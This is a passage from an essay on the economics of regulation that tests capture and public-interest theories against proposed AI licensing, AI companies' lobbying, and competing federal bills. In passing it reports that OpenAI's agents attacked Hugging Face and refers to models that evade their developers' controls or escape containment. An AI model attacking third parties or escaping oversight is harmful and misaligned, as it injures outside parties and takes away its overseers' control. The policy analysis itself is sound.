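One prediction Peltzman drew from the model was that regulators gain least from regulating an oligopoly, a market with a few competing firms, because its price probably already lies between the competitive and monopoly levels. In the illustration, a regulator would gain nothing from regulating an oligopoly that charged 40. He thought this might help explain why governments regulated both apparent monopolies, such as telephone companies, and competitive trades, such as trucking and taxis.

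He also expected regulation to favour consumers more when an industry grows and producers more in a depression. If demand in the illustration rose to 140 − *p*, a monopolist would raise the price from 60 to 80, but the regulator would raise it only from 40 to 50. Growth gives the regulator more to share out, and consumers receive part of it.

Peltzman offered little evidence for all this. His most detailed test used coach fares on 29 American air routes. Flying costs less per mile on longer flights. An airline cartel could keep more of that saving as distance grew, but only up to about 600 miles, because few travellers would go farther by land. A regulator seeking wide support would spread the saving over all passengers, so the ratio of fares to costs would keep rising with distance beyond 600 miles. In 1968 the ratio did rise beyond that distance, but by 1974 the pattern had vanished because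 the regulator had moved fares towards costs. Peltzman admitted that his model offered no insight into the change.

### What the theories predict about AI licences

Stigler's hypothesis implies that leading AI developers will seek control of entry if they have the political power to get it. A licence would suit them better than a subsidy, which new developers could also claim. It might also restrict models that anyone can download, which are substitutes for the ones that companies sell access to.

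Several legal writers expect similar effects from AI regulation. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) predicts that licensing would shut out many would-be entrants and entrench incumbents. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval scheme for frontier models, concedes that smaller firms may be unable to afford an expensive process. Neither statement is a measurement, and the size of the barrier would depend on the price of approval and who needs it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, industry's superior information and concentrated resources all make capture more likely. Concentrated resources help an industry obtain a law. Superior information is probably more useful later, when an agency must decide what counts as a safe model and ask the developers how their models work.

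But Stigler's study of occupations gives some reasons for doubt. Barbers serve a scattered public that will not organise against them, while AI developers also sell to large businesses that could fight a licence if it raised prices. Stigler also found that occupations with a national market tended to be unlicensed or only partly licensed, since it is hard to control entry to one part of a market. AI models cross national borders even more easily than accountants cross state lines, so a licence to train models in the United States would offer little protection from foreign developers unless it also covered the use or sale of their models.

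Posner's analysis suggests that the few frontier developers could organise easily. It is less clear whether they would want the same law, since OpenAI and IBM gave the Senate different advice in 2023. Posner noted that such differences can make firms more active, because each wants to influence the form of the regulation. For example, a developer with a large safety staff would prefer expensive tests, while one with many small models would care more about where the threshold lies.

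If Peltzman is right, the result should be a compromise. Incumbents might get a costly testing requirement but have to accept exemptions for small firms, or conditions that please their customers. His other predictions conflict for frontier AI. The industry is an oligopoly, which should make it unattractive to regulate, but it is also growing fast, which should make it attractive. Peltzman noted that new regulation had often arrived in growing industries, such as electricity early in the twentieth century and drugs in the 1960s. His model does not determine which effect is larger, so for AI it remains nearly as vague as the theory Posner criticised.

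The model also has a more important limit. Peltzman was writing about the control of prices and entry, and a safety licence affects prices only indirectly. He also set market failures aside, so his model assumes that one group can gain only at another's expense and leaves out people outside the market. Suppose that each unit in the illustration did 30 worth of harm to outsiders. Competition would then yield a net benefit of 800, which is a surplus of 3,200 minus 2,400 of harm. At the regulated price of 40, buyers would take fewer units, and the net benefit would be 1,200. The public would be better off even though the regulator had thought only about support from producers and consumers. The model therefore cannot show that a safety licence is unnecessary.

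Peltzman (1981), in *Current Developments in the Economics of Regulation*, discussed a study of water-pollution rules for paper mills that burdened new mills more than established ones. By the study's rough estimate, the established mills gained about $200 million. The rules might also have reduced pollution, and Peltzman saw no contradiction in a regulation that both corrects a market failure and protects incumbents.

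But he thought economists had measured the protection much more carefully than the failure. "Conjuring up rationales for regulation is too easy a sport," he wrote, and he wanted to know whether the problems regulation was supposed to solve were trivial or large. A supporter of AI licensing who accepts this has to estimate the harm a licence would prevent, and an opponent has to estimate how many competitors it would keep out.

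## Where the theories disagree about AI, and what the record shows

Without reliable estimates of either quantity, both sides argue from indirect evidence, such as what AI companies tell Congress, what rules would cost them and which bills they support.

### Does support for a rule reveal a motive?

The economist Bruce Yandle named his theory of regulation "bootleggers and Baptists" after two groups that supported bans on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists had moral reasons, while bootleggers wanted their legal competitors closed for a day. Yandle argues that a rule is especially durable when one group supports it on principle and another for the money. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, he suggested that Altman played both parts. Altman spoke of risks to humanity, but licensing could also protect OpenAI's early lead, especially if the company helped write the standards. Yandle did not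 claim to know Altman's motive, writing that his appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?"

The theory therefore does little to identify motives. It is meant to explain which rules succeed, and so far it has done this poorly for AI. By Yandle's own account, Microsoft and Google soon joined Altman in calling for regulation, and many people with no stake in the companies feared the technology. Congress still created no licence. The theory does little to explain the role of opponents, who were also well organised in this case.

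In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported California's SB 53, which spared companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks, by then out of that post, repeated the charge in August 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* He argued that only Anthropic could easily comply with the rules it wanted, so they would eliminate startups and open models. He also predicted long queues for approval and an advantage for China. Amodei answered that Anthropic tried to design rules that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones, and that many of the rules it favoured exempted firms with low revenue or less capable models.

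Anyone can check Amodei's reply against the text of a bill, but the reply doesn't settle his motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown that September. A slowdown that bound every developer equally would tend to preserve its lead. Sacks's motives deserve the same scrutiny. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, questioned the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests, and Sacks, as an investor in technology firms, may have such interests too.

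Actions that could hurt a company are better evidence of sincerity than essays. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Its rivals were free to continue, so Anthropic could lose some of its lead. The delay is some evidence that he is sincere, although a reputation for caution is also worth money to a company that sells to cautious businesses.

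Altman has argued both for and against licensing. He proposed a licensing agency in 2023, but in May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. In June 2026 he was urging Congress to reject such approvals and fund testing by the Commerce Department instead (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, 2026). By 10 September OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). Euronews described this as a reversal in *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). Such a gate would amount to a licence if a government agency decided which models passed.

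Public-interest theory explains the change of September 2026 fairly well. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. A company that has just learned its models are more dangerous than it thought might well ask for stricter rules. The change of 2025 is harder to explain this way. Altman had said in 2023 that licences were meant for later, more capable models, so his support should have grown as those models arrived. He may have come to worry more about China, a danger he had already mentioned in 2023.

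Capture theory better explains Altman's opposition to licensing in 2025. A licence was worth most to OpenAI in 2023, when it was clearly ahead. By 2025 it had strong rivals that a licence would not have removed, and licensing could have delayed its own products. Capture theory can also explain September 2026 if OpenAI expected stricter state laws and preferred a single national one. But a theory that can explain every reversal afterwards has the fault that Posner called sponginess. A more mundane explanation also fits all three dates: Altman asked for a licence when senators were considering one, opposed it under an administration that disliked it, and asked for binding rules after an alarming summer.

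### Who bears the cost?

Sacks's charge depends on compliance costs weighing more heavily on small firms. Suppose, for illustration, that a licensing law costs every developer $20 million a year, mostly for staff, security and outside tests. That is 0.1% of revenue for a firm with $20 billion in revenue and 40% for a firm with $50 million. The law could ruin the smaller firm even if it applies the same rules to both.

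Now suppose that the law exempts firms with less than $500 million in revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost without exemption | Cost with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0 |
| $490 million | 4.1% | 0 |
| $510 million | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The exemption protects the smallest firm but creates a problem for one about to cross the threshold. If such a firm has a 10% profit margin before compliance costs, it earns $49 million on revenue of $490 million. At $510 million in revenue, its profit falls to $31 million because it now has to pay the $20 million compliance cost. It won't earn $49 million again until revenue reaches $690 million. Its owners have a reason to delay growth or to sell the firm to an incumbent that already pays the cost. Lawmakers could soften the jump by phasing in the duties, but they would then have to decide which safety measures a mid-sized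 developer can do without.

Revenue can also be a misleading measure of what an AI company can afford. A new company might earn $50 million while spending $1.2 billion of its investors' money on research. The law would take 40% of its revenue but less than 2% of its research budget. Anthropic's June framework would cover this company if it trained a large enough model, because the framework counts spending as well as revenue. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that worries about entry barriers made little sense when a single training run cost a billion dollars. That is a good reply to complaints about the price of tests but a weaker one to complaints about delay, since an incumbent can keep selling its older models while it waits for approval and a newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

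Kahn accepts that large firms comply more cheaply but doubts that this matters much. San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000. The example shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant is cheap, so a rule that deterred one new restaurant in ten would still leave plenty of choice. Deterring one new frontier AI developer might remove the only serious challenger for years.

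Exemptions are weak evidence for either theory, because both predict them. A legislature serving the public would exempt firms that cannot build dangerous models. The politician in Peltzman's model would exempt them to reduce opposition, and incumbents might agree because those firms do not threaten them yet. A requirement that is expensive for newcomers and does nothing to prevent accidents would be stronger evidence of capture.

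### Strict entry rules or weak ones?

Stigler expected a powerful industry to seek control over entry, but most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and policy organisations, and did not contact anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Only three of the experts discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of those thought developers were not yet trying to build barriers to competition because they had not successfully commercialised their products.

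That reason no longer holds. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cited. The study is better evidence about how companies exert influence. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting (in 15 interviews), meaning efforts to shape which problems and solutions policymakers consider. They also mentioned advocacy, such as private meetings with officials (13); influence over academic research (10); information management, in which companies withhold or select what they tell the government (9); the prestige of technical experts and executives (7); and influence over the media (7). These are counts of opinions and do not measure how much any method changed a law. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

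A former congressional staffer in the study described how the same rule could be weak for some companies and strict for others. A large company might want the law to require what it already does. The rule would then cost that company almost nothing extra, but its competitors would have to spend money to reach the same level. Asking whether a bill is strict is therefore too simple without also asking for which companies.

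The best test so far is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to a few congressional offices and Politico published in October 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the company's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced an obvious rival, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Hashim (2026) compared the two bills in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* and found Anthropic's much weaker overall.

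Both bills require third-party evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act includes standards and licensing for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves and then register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Even so, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected auditors to compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic's framework had suggested exploring licences for evaluators, so on this point the company asked Congress for less than it had discussed in public.

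The draft also made it hard to block a model. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The attack on Hugging Face probably would not have met that standard. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how a ban might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

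The case for involving a court is respectable, and much stronger than the case for the one-sided list of harms. Posner thought judges were harder for interest groups to influence than agencies, and Anthropic had recently dealt with an unpredictable government when the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also takes the danger of abuse seriously, but argues that officials should be able to stop a model first and then quickly defend the decision in court. That would protect a developer from a long unjustified ban without leaving a dangerous model in use while the court decides.

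The bills were closer on preemption. Both would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but leave child safety laws alone. Anthropic's draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law. Hashim added that, under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. But he found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

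Within days, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company would revise the draft's preemption language to give states a clearer role in setting evaluator standards and in regulating whether developers can shut down a model. He defended court review as a guard against abuse but said the standard must not be so high that the government could never use the power. He also said that the damage threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include employee-like access for evaluators and a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These principles are considerably more demanding than the draft, but it is easier to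 support a principle than a clause that a court can enforce.

The draft fits Stigler's prediction badly. A company trying to keep out rivals would want expensive tests and strictly licensed evaluators, and would not exempt small firms. The draft better fits Peltzman's later view that industries often resist new regulation, then help to shape it once they can't avoid it. It also fits the experts' fear of weak rules. On the public-interest reading, Anthropic may have wanted a bill that could pass and that a hostile administration could not misuse, but this does not explain why the draft would have stopped states from also acting.

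In Yandle's terms, the Baptists rejected the bootleggers' bill. They could do so because the text had leaked and they had a rival bill to compare it with.

### Is there one industry interest?

Companies with stakes in AI have also funded political groups on opposite sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

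This fits poorly with the simple version of capture theory, in which an industry asks for regulation and gets it. In Posner's version, rivals fight over the form of a rule, but the theory is useful only if it can predict which of them will win. If money decided the outcome, Leading the Future should have had the advantage. The results so far are ambiguous. There is no federal licence, which suits the group's backers, but CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that by September OpenAI was asking for binding rules and backing the FRONTIER Act's independent audits. OpenAI's president had helped to fund opposition to strict rules, yet the company was now supporting a bill that critics of Anthropic considered tougher than Anthropic's own.

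The rivals share an interest in replacing state laws with a federal one. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both do this for frontier AI, and Leading the Future has also campaigned for a single national framework. Cimino said that Anthropic would accept preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, so the companies disagree about the terms. One national rule would spare developers from following several sets of requirements, but it would also give them one legislature to influence instead of many. How much the public gained would depend on whether the federal rule was stronger than the state laws it replaced, and critics of the October draft thought it was not.

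### The missing licence regime

All of this evidence concerns proposals and lobbying, so it cannot show who would gain once an agency began granting and refusing licences. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires frontier developers to get official permission before releasing a model.

China's registration system is the closest existing equivalent to a licence for frontier AI models. Since 2023, companies there have had to register many generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Officials have registered hundreds of services, so the system has not reserved the market for a handful of firms. But it is a poor guide to how a frontier licence would work, because it also covers ordinary chatbots and much of the review concerns political content. An agency that licensed frontier models for safety would produce more useful evidence,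 such as how long newcomers waited compared with incumbents and whether its tests had stopped a dangerous release.
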